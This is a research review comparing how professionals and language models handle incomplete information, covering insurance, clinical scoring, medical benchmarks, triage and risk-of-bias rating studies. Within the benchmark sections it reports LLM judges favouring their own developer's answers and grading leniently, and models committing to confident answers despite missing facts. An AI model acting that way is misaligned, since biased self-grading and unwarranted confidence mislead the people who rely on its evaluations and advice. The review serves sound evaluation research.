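Experiments on insurance pricing offer some evidence of what professionals do when no rule supplies the answer. For *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (1989), Hogarth and Kunreuther asked people trained in economics, including professional actuaries, to price insurance against a possible loss. The researchers sometimes presented the probability of the loss as firm and sometimes gave the same figure with a warning that it was very uncertain. When the loss was unlikely, participants acting as insurers asked for a higher price if the probability was uncertain, but this surcharge shrank as the loss became more likely. Participants acting as customers were less averse to uncertain probabilities than those acting as insurers, and preferred them to firm ones when the loss was very likely.

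For *Ambiguity and Underwriter Decision Processes* (1995), Kunreuther, Meszaros and colleagues surveyed underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer takes on and at what price, about cases such as earthquake damage to a factory and a leaking underground tank. The underwriters asked for 1.43 to 1.77 times the premium for a well-specified risk when both the probability and the size of the loss were uncertain. They asked for a smaller increase when only one of the two was uncertain.

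How much insurers charge for an uncertain risk also depends on why it is uncertain. In *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (2007), Cabantous distinguished between experts who agree on a range of probabilities and experts who each give a precise figure but contradict one another. French insurance professionals charged extra in both situations, and more when the experts contradicted one another. Cabantous and colleagues later repeated the comparison with American insurers, who also charged more for contradictory estimates than for an agreed range when covering floods and hurricanes, but less when covering house fires.

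Insurers' surcharges for uncertain risks are the clearest experimental evidence that professionals are cautious when information is missing, but an insurer can add a surcharge without believing that claims are more likely. An insurer that sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim, should expect about 100 claims and will almost never see more than 130. If the chance could equally well be 0.5% or 1.5%, the average is still 1%, but there is an even chance that the insurer will face about 150 claims, because an error in the estimate affects every policy at once. An insurer with limited reserves has a good reason to charge more for this risk, even if its estimate for each policy is unchanged. In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (1993), Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros found that fear of insolvency influenced the prices that insurance professionals set.

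The participants were also answering questionnaires, not selling policies. They lacked a reliable probability, rather than a fact about one customer that somebody could look up.

### Evidence against the cautious professional

Intensive-care doctors who use the APACHE II score usually treat a missing measurement as normal. The score, which Knaus and colleagues published in 1985, rates how ill a patient is from 12 measurements, including temperature, heart rate and the acidity of the blood. Severely acidic blood adds four points, but if nobody measured the acidity, doctors usually add none.

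This established convention fills gaps optimistically, which can be sensible. Doctors often skip the test because the patient looks well, so a missing result may be mildly good news, as it was in the imaginary clinic whose doctors chose whom to test. The score is misleading when the hospital lacked the equipment or the patient died before anyone could take blood. It can also distort comparisons between hospitals, because patients in a unit that runs few tests look healthier on paper than they are, which makes the unit's death count look high against the score's prediction.

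Medical educators also train doctors to commit to a judgment when a case is incomplete. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains one method, the script concordance test. The candidate reads a short case that even experts can't settle, sometimes because data are missing. The candidate is then given a possible diagnosis, investigation or treatment, along with one new finding, and rates from −2 to +2 how strongly the finding counts against or for that option.

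A panel of 10 to 20 experienced physicians takes the same test, and each answer a candidate gives is scored by how many of them chose it, since there is no official right answer. If 15 physicians choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0, then −2 earns a full mark, −1 earns two fifteenths of a mark and 0 earns one fifteenth. Choosing 0 means that the finding makes no difference, and Fournier and colleagues warn that it is not meant for candidates who lack a clear opinion. A candidate who would rather telephone the laboratory has no way to say so. The test rewards using the available information as experienced colleagues would, which is a valuable skill but differs from knowing when to hold back.

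Physicians may also fail to notice how little they know. Meyer and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, gave 118 American physicians four written cases, two easier and two harder, and revealed each case in stages. The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests, so those who were confident but wrong may have been the least likely to seek information that could have revealed the mistake.

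This is strong evidence of overconfidence, and it resembles the failing critics see in language models. It isn't direct evidence about optimism, because a wrong diagnosis can be too alarming or too reassuring. The harder cases were also hard for reasons other than missing facts. Still, physicians must feel less certain before they become more cautious as information shrinks, and these physicians' confidence barely fell.

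Jin, Luca and Martin tested how people react to silence with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to the other player, who then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for being accurate, and the sender earned more when the guess was high. In theory, guessers should assume that a hidden number is a 1, just as buyers should distrust a car without an inspection report. Senders did tend to hide low numbers, but many guessers guessed too high when the number was hidden. Repeated feedback on the true numbers made them more sceptical.

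Research on products with missing details is more mixed. *Evaluation of Partially Described Multiattribute Options* (Yates, Jagacinski and Faber, 1978) found that people tended to rate options lower when their descriptions were incomplete, which looks like caution. But people often don't notice that anything is missing, which Kardes and Sanbonmatsu call *omission neglect* in a 2003 article of that name. They then judge a product as firmly as if the description were complete. When they compare it with a product that has a fuller description, they notice the gap more easily and their opinions become more moderate.

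The guessers and shoppers weren't professionals, so neither line of research can refute a claim about experienced ones. But both suggest that experience must provide feedback, which the guessers needed before they distrusted silence, and something to compare a description with, which shoppers need before they notice that information is missing. A physician can use a checklist for that comparison, and an engineer can use a table of required samples.

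### Where the caution comes from

Blame is the most obvious explanation. If a physician sends home a man who then collapses, everybody can see the mistake, but few people hear about an unnecessary blood test. A physician who wants to avoid blame will therefore order more tests than the patient's interests justify.

An experiment by Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker suggests that fear of other people's judgement can account for a good deal of ambiguity aversion. In *Causes of Ambiguity Aversion* (2008), participants chose between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds to win one of two films on DVD. The usual preference for known odds disappeared when the experimenters didn't know which film a participant preferred, and so couldn't tell a win from a loss. These participants had no professional reputation to protect, so the effect might well be larger for someone who could face a disciplinary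 panel over a mistake.

Liability is one form of blame that researchers can measure outside the laboratory. For *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber used a rule in American military law that barred active-duty service members from suing over negligent treatment in military hospitals but allowed relatives treated there to sue. The results suggest that immunity from lawsuits reduces inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This indicates that the threat of lawsuits causes some medical caution, but the effect is modest, and doctors who can't be sued still have conscience, habit and the opinion of colleagues as reasons for caution.

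Training could make professionals pessimistic as well as cautious. Emergency physicians learn to rule out the deadliest explanation for a symptom before the most likely one, and case conferences focus on missed diagnoses. This teaches a sensible order of work, but it may also make rare disasters seem more common than they are. To distinguish pessimism from caution, a researcher would have to ask physicians how likely they think each explanation is, as well as what they would do. The insurance studies asked for prices, so they don't distinguish the two either.

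Professionals can also hold back because they can usually find out more, and some rules give them a financial reason to do so. Under the 2005 version of Eurocode 8, an engineer who moves from "limited" to "normal" knowledge of a building can assume 12.5% more strength from the same average reading, which may spare the owner the cost of reinforcing it. The tenfold margin for children gives a pesticide maker a similar reason to pay for studies. If the engineer had only a written description and could not drill another sample, they would still have to assume a lower strength, but the rule could no longer lead to a better answer.

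This evidence suggests that much of professionals' caution comes from the rules and incentives around them. The physicians in Meyer and colleagues' study worked from written cases, with no patient to harm, and their confidence hardly changed when their diagnoses were less accurate. The insurers are the main counterexample, since they added a surcharge even with no money at stake, although they may have been following their usual office habits. None of these studies gave the same professionals the same incomplete cases with and without a rule or a threat of blame, so they can't separate the professionals' own caution from the effect of their setting.

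The distinction matters when comparing professionals with a language model, because a prompt can include a rule. A model that has the table of confidence factors can divide 27 by 1.35 as well as an engineer can. If only the engineer has the table, any difference between their answers may be due more to the table than to either of them.

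## Medical cases with details removed

Medicine provides the most direct tests of whether models become more optimistic as they get less information, because a researcher can delete part of a complete case and compare the answers. Most of these tests measure whether a model detects that information is missing, and few measure whether its errors are too optimistic or too cautious.

### Questions without their images

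In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on two sets of multiple-choice questions, NEJM and JAMA, named after medical journals. Each question pairs a short case with an image, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 81% to 68% on the NEJM set and from 87% to 83% on the JAMA set. The image evidently wasn't necessary for many of the questions, so it wasn't a mistake to answer those without it.

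The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. Some consisted of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Random guessing would score 20%. Without the images, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 all scored between 37% and 38%. The older GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer. Gu and colleagues suggest that refusing may have been the better response, although it was scored as a failure.

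To find out how the other models beat chance without the images, the researchers changed the answer options. Shuffling them lowered GPT-5's score from 38% to 32%, and replacing all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions lowered it to 20%. Irrelevant options should make a question easier, and when GPT-5 could see the image, they raised its score from 66% to 91%. Without the image, GPT-5 seems to have relied on familiar combinations of questions and options, which were no longer there after the wrong options were replaced.

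In another version, "Unknown" replaced one wrong option. Scores rose by 5 to 8 percentage points, apparently because the models dismissed "Unknown" and had one fewer plausible disease to rule out. But the prompt told them to reply only with an option, and "Unknown" earned no marks, so a medical student taking the same exam would guess too. The tests are good evidence that models choose a diagnosis despite missing details under exam conditions. They don't measure optimism, because the models were choosing among diagnoses and nobody sorted the errors into reassuring and alarming ones.

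### Conversations cut short

Afrasyab applied the idea to written advice, where a model can ask for missing information. The study used 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations for testing models. It deleted the second half of the user's last message in each and gave the shortened conversations to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is cheaper than the other three. An answer passed if it acknowledged that something was missing, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. Otherwise it counted as over-commitment.

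At first, GPT-5.5 was the only judge. Afrasyab later had all four models grade all 200 answers, which made it possible to exclude the judge from a model's own developer. A separate test used 100 questions from MedQA, a set of American medical licensing questions. In one version, Afrasyab deleted the correct option and added "None of the other answers is correct." In the other, he deleted the patient's case and added an option saying that there wasn't enough information. The table gives the share of answers in which a model committed to an answer when it shouldn't have.

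| Model | Conversations, GPT-5.5 judging | Conversations, other developers' models judging | Exam, correct option deleted | Exam, case deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% | 18% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% | 12% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% | 6% | 15% |

All four models answered 92% to 96% of the intact exam questions correctly, so a lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain these failures. A fixed tendency to over-commit doesn't explain them either, because Opus over-committed least often in conversation but most often in the exam. Gemini over-committed most often in conversation but was best at noticing that the correct exam option had been removed. Either test alone would therefore have been misleading about both models. The contrast between them held when Afrasyab tripled the number of exam questions.

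Over-commitment in conversation also depended on the prompt. If an answer passes only when more than half the judges approve it, no model failed on 26 of the 50 prompts, and all four failed on 3.

Some of the failures are less alarming than the label "over-commitment" suggests. One truncated message read "Is doing only 1 line of coke s". Gemini remarked that the question seemed to be cut off, guessed the rest and replied that the short answer was no. The judge marked this as over-commitment, but if the missing word was "safe", the error leans towards caution. In another case, GPT-5.5 wrote a full three-month plan for a woman with mild postpartum depression without pointing out that important details might be missing. That looks more like optimism, although she had written that she had good support and no harmful thoughts. The study's pass mark covers both cases but doesn't record whether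 either response leaned towards caution or optimism.

### Forgiving judges

Two clinicians with no ties to the developers rated 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them. One approved 52% and the other 70%. The four LLM judges approved between 66% (Grok) and 84% (GPT-5.5) of the same answers. Afrasyab, a physician, approved 54% of them.

All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician, and Grok was slightly stricter. How lenient LLM judges appear therefore depends a good deal on which clinician they are compared with. The two clinicians agreed on 37 of the 50 answers, and Afrasyab points out that their disagreement may reflect two defensible policies. One doctor may want questions before any advice, while another accepts conditional advice if it states the uncertainty.

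Adding more judges didn't remove the problem. All four judges approved 31 of the answers, but the stricter clinician rejected 8 of those and the more lenient clinician rejected 5.

The judges may have been more generous when information really was missing. They approved 27 percentage points more answers than the human majority did when the shortened prompt was unanswerable, but only 14 points more when it was still answerable. A judge that overlooks the same gap as the model it is grading would be expected to show this pattern. This is only weak evidence, because there were just 50 answers and Afrasyab both classified the prompts and helped form the human majority.

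Judges also favoured models from their own developer. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own answers, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average. Part of that difference arose because GPT-5.5 graded every model leniently. After Afrasyab allowed for this, about 10 points remained, too few to rule out chance for a single model. To test all four models together, Afrasyab calculated the effect for each of the 24 possible ways to match the judges to the models. The true matching gave the largest effect, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. That is the strongest result possible with 24 matchings, but it rests on only four pairs, and a judge may simply like a familiar style of writing. The effect mattered most for GPT-5.5, which ranked second when it graded itself and third when the others graded it.

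The study reveals less about how models compare with professionals than it first appears to, because the clinicians rated answers and never responded to the shortened messages themselves. A busy doctor who received half a message might also have guessed the rest. The study also can't show that over-commitment rises as information falls, because Afrasyab scored the answers to complete messages on a different scale, for general quality.

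The deletions were also crude. Of the 33 different prompts behind the clinicians' sample, 24 broke off in the middle of a word, which is much easier to notice than a missing drug allergy in a fluent message. Only 19 were truly underdetermined, and 7 were requests for rewriting or paperwork, where medical uncertainty wasn't relevant. The models still over-committed when the analysis was restricted to clinical questions with a real gap. Under the rule that more than half the judges must approve, the rates were 7% for Opus, 21% for both GPT-5.5 and Grok, and 32% for Gemini.

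The exam results have a similar weakness. When Afrasyab deleted the cases from a second set of questions, MedMCQA, the models picked a definite answer 86% to 92% of the time. But most of these questions can be answered from their last line alone, so a definite answer was often reasonable.

### Adding one fact at a time

Researchers can also start with an incomplete case and add to it. In the script concordance test, for example, doctors rate how far a new finding should shift a diagnosis or plan. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, led a team that gave this test to language models. The team's preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 questions from 10 sets of medical tests. The human results came from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained doctors).

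Each answer from −2 to +2 earns marks according to how many experts on the panel chose it, so the scoring is sensitive to small differences in belief. A candidate who chooses −2 when nearly all the experts chose −1 has the direction right but loses most of the mark for overreacting.

The team had tested ten models by the time the study appeared in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. Models equalled or beat students on several of the tests but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

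The models, especially those trained for reasoning, chose the extreme answers too often. They also often failed to choose 0 when a finding made no difference. Education News Canada's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) likewise reports that the models often failed to recognize when a new fact was irrelevant.

This is good evidence of overconfidence, because a single finding changed the models' answers more than the experts', but not of optimism, since the extreme answers could lean either way. The test's design also favours doctors, since the answer key consists of other doctors' answers. If physicians as a group react too little to new evidence, a model that reacted correctly would lose marks. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

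Two other studies revealed cases in stages, and their results seem to contradict each other. One, reported by Managed Healthcare Executive, tested 21 models on 29 written cases. Once the models had all the information, they named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Medical Economics. They failed to produce a suitable list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the work, says the models struggle at the start of a case, when they have little information.

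In a 2026 study in *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 and attending physicians the same 76 emergency cases at several stages of care. The model outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, according to epocrates' summary of the study. In the emergency cases, its lead was largest at the earliest stage, when the least information was available, and was no longer statistically significant by admission.

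Both results can be right, because a model may guess the correct diagnosis early more often than a physician does and still be poor at keeping the alternatives open. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd objects to the scoring in another part of the *Science* study, which produced a widely quoted 89% for the AI against 34% for doctors. The scoring added up points for 22 items and took none away for needless or wrong tests. A model can do well on such a scale, and look thorough and careful, by listing everything without deciding anything. The emergency cases come closest to testing the popular claim, since the AI and the physicians saw the same incomplete information, but the researchers measured accuracy rather than caution.

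### Which way triage errors lean

Triage is more useful for this purpose because its errors can be classed as optimistic or cautious. Sending an emergency patient to a routine appointment is optimistic, and sending a patient with a sore throat to the emergency department is cautious, perhaps overly so.

Several 2026 studies report such errors without varying the information. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 questions about breathing problems to three models. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. For the 50 most dangerous questions, the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%. These rates are worrying, but the researchers had excluded any question "too incomplete to support a clinical judgement", which is the kind of question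 this section is about.

Other models did better on urology. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 fairly complete cases, half of them emergencies, and gave each to six models three times. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised every emergency every time. Claude Opus 4.8, the least reliable, failed to send 6.7% of emergencies to the emergency department. The models sent at most 4% of the non-emergencies there, but had more trouble deciding between an outpatient appointment and watching symptoms at home.

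Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, tested seven models on the records of 39,375 real patients at a Greek hospital. All seven tended to over-triage, rating patients as more urgent than the physicians who had seen them did. When the models predicted who needed admission to hospital, Qwen and DeepSeek produced three to five times as many needless admissions as missed ones. The instant version of GPT-5, though too cautious about urgency, was too optimistic about admission and missed more than three quarters of the patients whom the physicians admitted.

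The Greek records also had gaps. Vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure were missing mainly for patients who were plainly not very ill, because staff hadn't bothered to measure them. This is an example of informative missingness, in which the absence of a value is itself evidence, here that the patient was less ill. A model without information about this practice might reasonably rate such a patient as more urgent than the physician did. Nedos and colleagues compared results by clinic and by admission but not by whether the vital signs were present, so we can't tell how much of the over-triage came from those gaps.

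Professionals other than physicians could also serve as the benchmark. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave the same rating as physicians to 53% of the children, GPT-4o to 76% and Grok 3 to 47%. The result of comparing models with professionals would therefore depend on which model and which profession were used.

One triage study did vary the information. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the health service that OpenAI launched that January. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One included vital signs, laboratory results and examination findings, and the other gave only the symptoms and medical history. ChatGPT Health answered 16 variants of every version, which differed in details such as the patient's race and sex. Half of the scenarios had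 a single correct level of care, and these produced the following errors:

| Correct level of care | Too urgent, with measurements | Too urgent, without | Not urgent enough, with measurements | Not urgent enough, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 34% | 95% | – | – |
| Doctor within weeks | 0% | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 13% | 31% | 1% | 1% |
| Emergency department | – | – | 56% | 47% |

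Removing the measurements raised the number of answers that were too urgent from 32 to 87, out of 208 where that error was possible. The number that were not urgent enough barely changed, from 21 to 22 out of 176. ChatGPT Health was more cautious with less information, contrary to the popular claim.

Some of that caution may have been reasonable. The stay-at-home cases included palpitations, rectal bleeding and blood in the urine after exercise, and a sensible doctor might well want to see such a patient without an examination or a test result to go on. The 95% count as errors because the supplementary tables list the same correct level of care for both versions of a scenario. Three physicians classified each version independently before agreeing on that level, but the tables don't give their separate ratings, so they don't show whether the physicians also leaned towards caution when the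 measurements were missing.

News reports covered a different finding, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma scenario produced 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health did not under-triage any of the four textbook emergencies, which included stroke and severe allergic reaction, in 128 answers.

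More information didn't reliably help with the two hard cases. ChatGPT Health sent the diabetic patient to the emergency department all 16 times when it had only the symptoms. When it also had the blood results, it chose a doctor's appointment within 24 to 48 hours 5 of 16 times. The optimism here came from facts it had been given, and in some of those answers it called the normal potassium or the stable vital signs reassuring.

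Reassurance from other people had a similar effect. In scenarios where two levels of care were acceptable, the share of recommendations that shifted rose from 3% to 13% when family or friends played down the symptoms. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that most of the shifts were towards less urgent care.

The prompt also required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask clarifying questions, the most natural response to missing information. OpenAI objected in a statement to Pulse Today that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the service.

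*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examines a version of that objection. The researchers couldn't access ChatGPT Health in their region, so they tested other leading models on 17 scenarios, once under exam-style constraints and once with messages written as a patient would write them. They also ran the asthma case 25 times per condition with identical content, changing only whether the model had to pick a letter or could answer freely. They concluded that the format caused part of the measured failure.

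## Where models rate more favourably than experts, and where more strictly

In most comparisons outside patient care, models and experts rate things such as the trustworthiness of a clinical trial, the quality of an explanation or an employee's performance. Models are more generous than experts on some of these tasks and stricter on others. Few studies also varied how much the raters knew, so most of these differences show only leniency or strictness, not how raters respond to missing information.

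Clinical trials are the best place to start because reviewers can formally record a gap in a trial report by answering "no information" in RoB 2, the Cochrane tool described earlier. The tool's favourable rating is "low risk", which means readers can trust the result.

### Who answers "no information"

*ROBOTO2* (Hevia, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with trained reviewers on the tool's questions about 245 trials in children. The paper describes the models as overly conservative, with too many "no information" answers and too many high-risk ratings. However, not all four models answered "no information" too often. The table below gives two error rates, calculated from the paper's published counts with the reviewers' answers taken as correct.

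| Model | False commitment (a definite answer where reviewers found no information) | False abstention ("no information" where reviewers gave a definite answer) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 2% |

GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four models, gave a definite answer to practically every question that the reviewers thought the report left open. GPT-4o chose "no information" nearly twice as often as the reviewers did, yet it still gave a definite answer to about a third of those questions. Llama chose "no information" about as often as the reviewers, but mostly for different questions. A model can therefore abstain too readily on some questions and commit too readily on others in the same set of trials, so a single label such as "conservative" describes only part of its behaviour.

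Many of the false abstentions may also have been correct for the text the model was given. The reviewers had the whole trial report. The models had it in some runs, but in others they saw only the one, three or five passages that a search program ranked as most relevant to the question. The top-ranked passage was the one the reviewers had relied on only 27% of the time, and the top five included it only 52% of the time.

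This makes the study one of the few that varied the amount of information, at least for the models. Claude's agreement with the reviewers rose from 0.60 with one passage to 0.71 with the whole paper, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Hevia and colleagues report that more text somewhat reduced the tendency to answer "no information" or rate trials as high risk. So the models were more cautious when they had less to read, contrary to the popular claim. The reviewers never worked from single passages, so it is unknown whether they would have become even more cautious.

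### Ratings of whole trials

Hevia and colleagues also compared overall ratings for another 276 trials. The automated system rated 101 of them as high risk, while the reviewers rated 47 that way. The system then ran on GPT-3.5, which almost never answered "no information", so a model can rate trials strictly even if it rarely reports that information is missing. The reviewers saw the system's answers before settling on their own, which may have narrowed the difference.

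*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lean in ChatGPT-o3, a reasoning model. The model rated 34% of 50 trials as high risk. A panel of reviewers who hadn't seen its ratings rated 22% as high risk, and the figure in the published reviews from which the trials came was 12%. A harsher application of the panel's standard doesn't fully explain the difference, because the model rated only 5 of the panel's 11 high-risk trials as high risk, along with 12 others.

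*Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* (Taneri, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4o's ratings of 84 trials with those of Cochrane reviewers. The model was stricter than the reviewers on 20 trials and more lenient on 14, so if anything the result agrees with those of the other studies. The abstract suggests the opposite, because it reports a sensitivity of 53% for high-risk trials, which would mean that the model missed nearly half of them. But the reviewers rated 27 trials as high risk, and the model agreed on 21 of those, or 78%. The 53% is the share of the model's own 40 high-risk ratings that the reviewers had also given. The sample is narrow, since 60 of the trials came from a single review of exercise for people with Parkinson's disease.

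*Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) found the model more lenient than human reviewers. ChatGPT-4o was given only the methods section of each report for 75 trials from Cochrane reviews that had used RoB 1, the older version of the risk-of-bias tool. It rated 30 trials as high risk, against the reviewers' 53, and rated 12 of those 53 as low risk. Overall, it was more lenient than the reviewers on 30 trials and stricter on 7.

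Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, gave four models the same prompt and the same 100 trials, and compared the models' ratings with published RoB 2 ratings. They describe an overall shift towards "some concerns" or "high" in the models' ratings. But their accuracy figures imply that the number of trials rated "high" varied widely between models, from 2 for Gemini Flash 2.0 to 29 for ChatGPT-o3.

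| Study | Model | Text supplied | Reviewers' high-risk ratings | Model's high-risk ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hevia and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Selected passages | 17% | 37% |
| Gandhi and colleagues | ChatGPT-o3 | Full report | 22% (panel), 12% (original authors) | 34% |
| Taneri | ChatGPT-4o | Full report | 32% | 48% |
| Rose and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | Methods section | 71% | 40% |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | ChatGPT-o3 | Full report, and protocol if available | 20% | 29% |
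| | DeepSeek v3 | Same | 20% | 26% |
| | Grok 3 | Same | 20% | 13% |
| | Gemini Flash 2.0 | Same | 20% | 2% |

Apart from Hevia and colleagues' comparison of passages with whole papers, none of these studies varied the information.

### Why the results conflict

Nyrhi and colleagues used the same trials and prompt throughout and still got four different answers, so the choice of model matters. But it can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT-4o was stricter than reviewers in Taneri's study and more lenient than reviewers in Rose and colleagues' study, only a month apart.

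Those two studies differed in, among other things, the text the models read. A methods section describes what the investigators planned to do. The number of participants who dropped out usually appears in the results, so a model that reads only the methods can't detect one of the most common flaws in a trial. Rose and colleagues' prompt allowed for this by offering "insufficient information" as an answer for each part of the tool. Read literally, its rules even made a trial high risk if one part had that answer and all the others were low. The model still rated the trials more favourably than the reviewers did. Of all the trial studies, this one looks most like the popular complaint that models give favourable ratings even when relevant facts are missing. But Rose and colleagues never ran the model on the full reports, and it might have been just as lenient with those.

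Prompts can also make models stricter. Gandhi and colleagues told ChatGPT-o3 to judge only by what each report stated, without extrapolating, while their own reviewers looked up missing details in trial registries. Gandhi and colleagues suspect that this instruction did much to make the model strict. The instruction also ruled out the favourable assumptions that RoB 2 allows about experienced trials units.

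Experts use that permission. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) quotes a Cochrane review in which the reviewers found no description of how a trial had concealed its treatment allocation. They noted that an experienced investigator and trial network had run it, and reasoned that "These details were likely omitted for word‐count purposes." They openly filled the gap in the trial's favour, which may well be justified given what they knew about the investigators. The study's own reviewers rated the same trials from the main text alone, which was also all that the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had. Averaged over the parts of the tool, Claude agreed with these reviewers 74% of the time and with the Cochrane reviewers 65% of the time. Some of the apparent difference between model and expert is therefore a difference between two groups of experts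 following different rules.

The strongest evidence that models are harsh about unreported details comes from *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026). Adam and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini excerpts that human reviewers had picked out as relevant from 128 studies of PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, and asked it to rate eight possible sources of bias in each study. GPT-5-mini was stricter than the reviewers' consensus in 33% of its ratings and more lenient in only 3%. When Adam and colleagues read both sets of explanations, the humans seemed to assume that methods were acceptable if a study didn't describe them, while the model rated the study down for leaving them out. On selective reporting, for example, 52 of 54 minor disagreements arose because the model marked a study down for not mentioning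 a plan fixed in advance. Adam and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its rating.

The 33% and 3% should be read with care because the reviewers gave the best possible rating, "low", in 924 of 1,007 cases, and a model that disagrees with that rating can only be stricter. Going by the published counts, in the 83 cases where the reviewers had some doubt, GPT-5-mini was more lenient 29 times, stricter 19 times and in agreement 35 times. A good part of its apparent strictness may therefore be ordinary inconsistency. When Adam and colleagues ran the task five times, the model gave the same rating every time in only 62% of cases.

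Something similar may be happening across the studies in the table. The reviewers' share of high-risk ratings ranges from 12% to 71%, while the models' share, excluding Grok and Gemini, ranges only from 26% to 48%. The models therefore look strict compared with reviewers who rarely choose "high" and lenient compared with those who usually do. This is only a pattern across a handful of studies, which also differed in their trials and tools, but it would be enough to explain the conflicting results even if no model has a fixed attitude to missing information. *ROBERTA on the Job* found a related pattern in a customised GPT tested on 20 trial reports. The GPT agreed with human assessors on everything they rated "low" or "some concerns", but was more lenient on what they rated "high".

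Experts are not necessarily right when they disagree with a model. A specialist on Adam and colleagues' team re-examined 85 cases in which either the model or the reviewers, but not both, had given a favourable rating. The specialist agreed with the reviewers in 40 cases and with the model in 26, and took a position in between in 19. This is weak evidence because the specialist knew which rating came from the model, but it suggests that the reviewers' assumptions were sometimes too favourable.

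### Does more text make models less strict?

Adam and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-5-mini searched the full papers for its own passages. Exact agreement with the reviewers rose from 64.5% (647 ratings) to 74.4% (748). They treat the two results as similar, but the change is relevant to the popular claim. The reviewers had chosen something other than "low" in only 83 cases, so both chose "low" in at least 665 of the 748 matches, compared with 612 when the model had only excerpts. The model therefore gave more favourable ratings with the whole paper and stricter ones with excerpts, which is the direction that Hevia and colleagues also reported. The two runs also differed in who chose the passages, so the extra text may not explain the whole change.

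Missing documents don't explain all of the models' strictness. Nyrhi and colleagues suspected that models were marking trials down because they couldn't find the trial protocols, which reviewers need to judge selective reporting. For trials without an available protocol, they replaced the model's rating on that part of the tool with the reviewers' rating and recalculated the overall result. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the reviewers went from 0.06 to 0.05 for ChatGPT-o3 and rose only from 0.12 to 0.19 for DeepSeek. Nyrhi and colleagues conclude that the models were too stringent in general. They also report that agreement on this tool is low even among trained reviewers, who usually reach only 0.15 to 0.20 with one another.

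Models can also record that information is missing and still rate too favourably. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment* includes 20 trials assessed on whether participants had stuck to their treatment. Most of the reports gave little information about this, so reviewers gave nearly all the trials the worst rating, high risk. Claude's own overall ratings agreed with theirs in 70% of cases, which means nearly all of its errors must have been lenient. Agreement rose to 90% when the researchers put Claude's answers to the detailed questions through the official algorithm in a spreadsheet. Claude had mostly recorded correctly what was missing, but went wrong when it weighed the answers itself. The reviewers had the same algorithm to keep them strict, much as engineers have their table of confidence factors.

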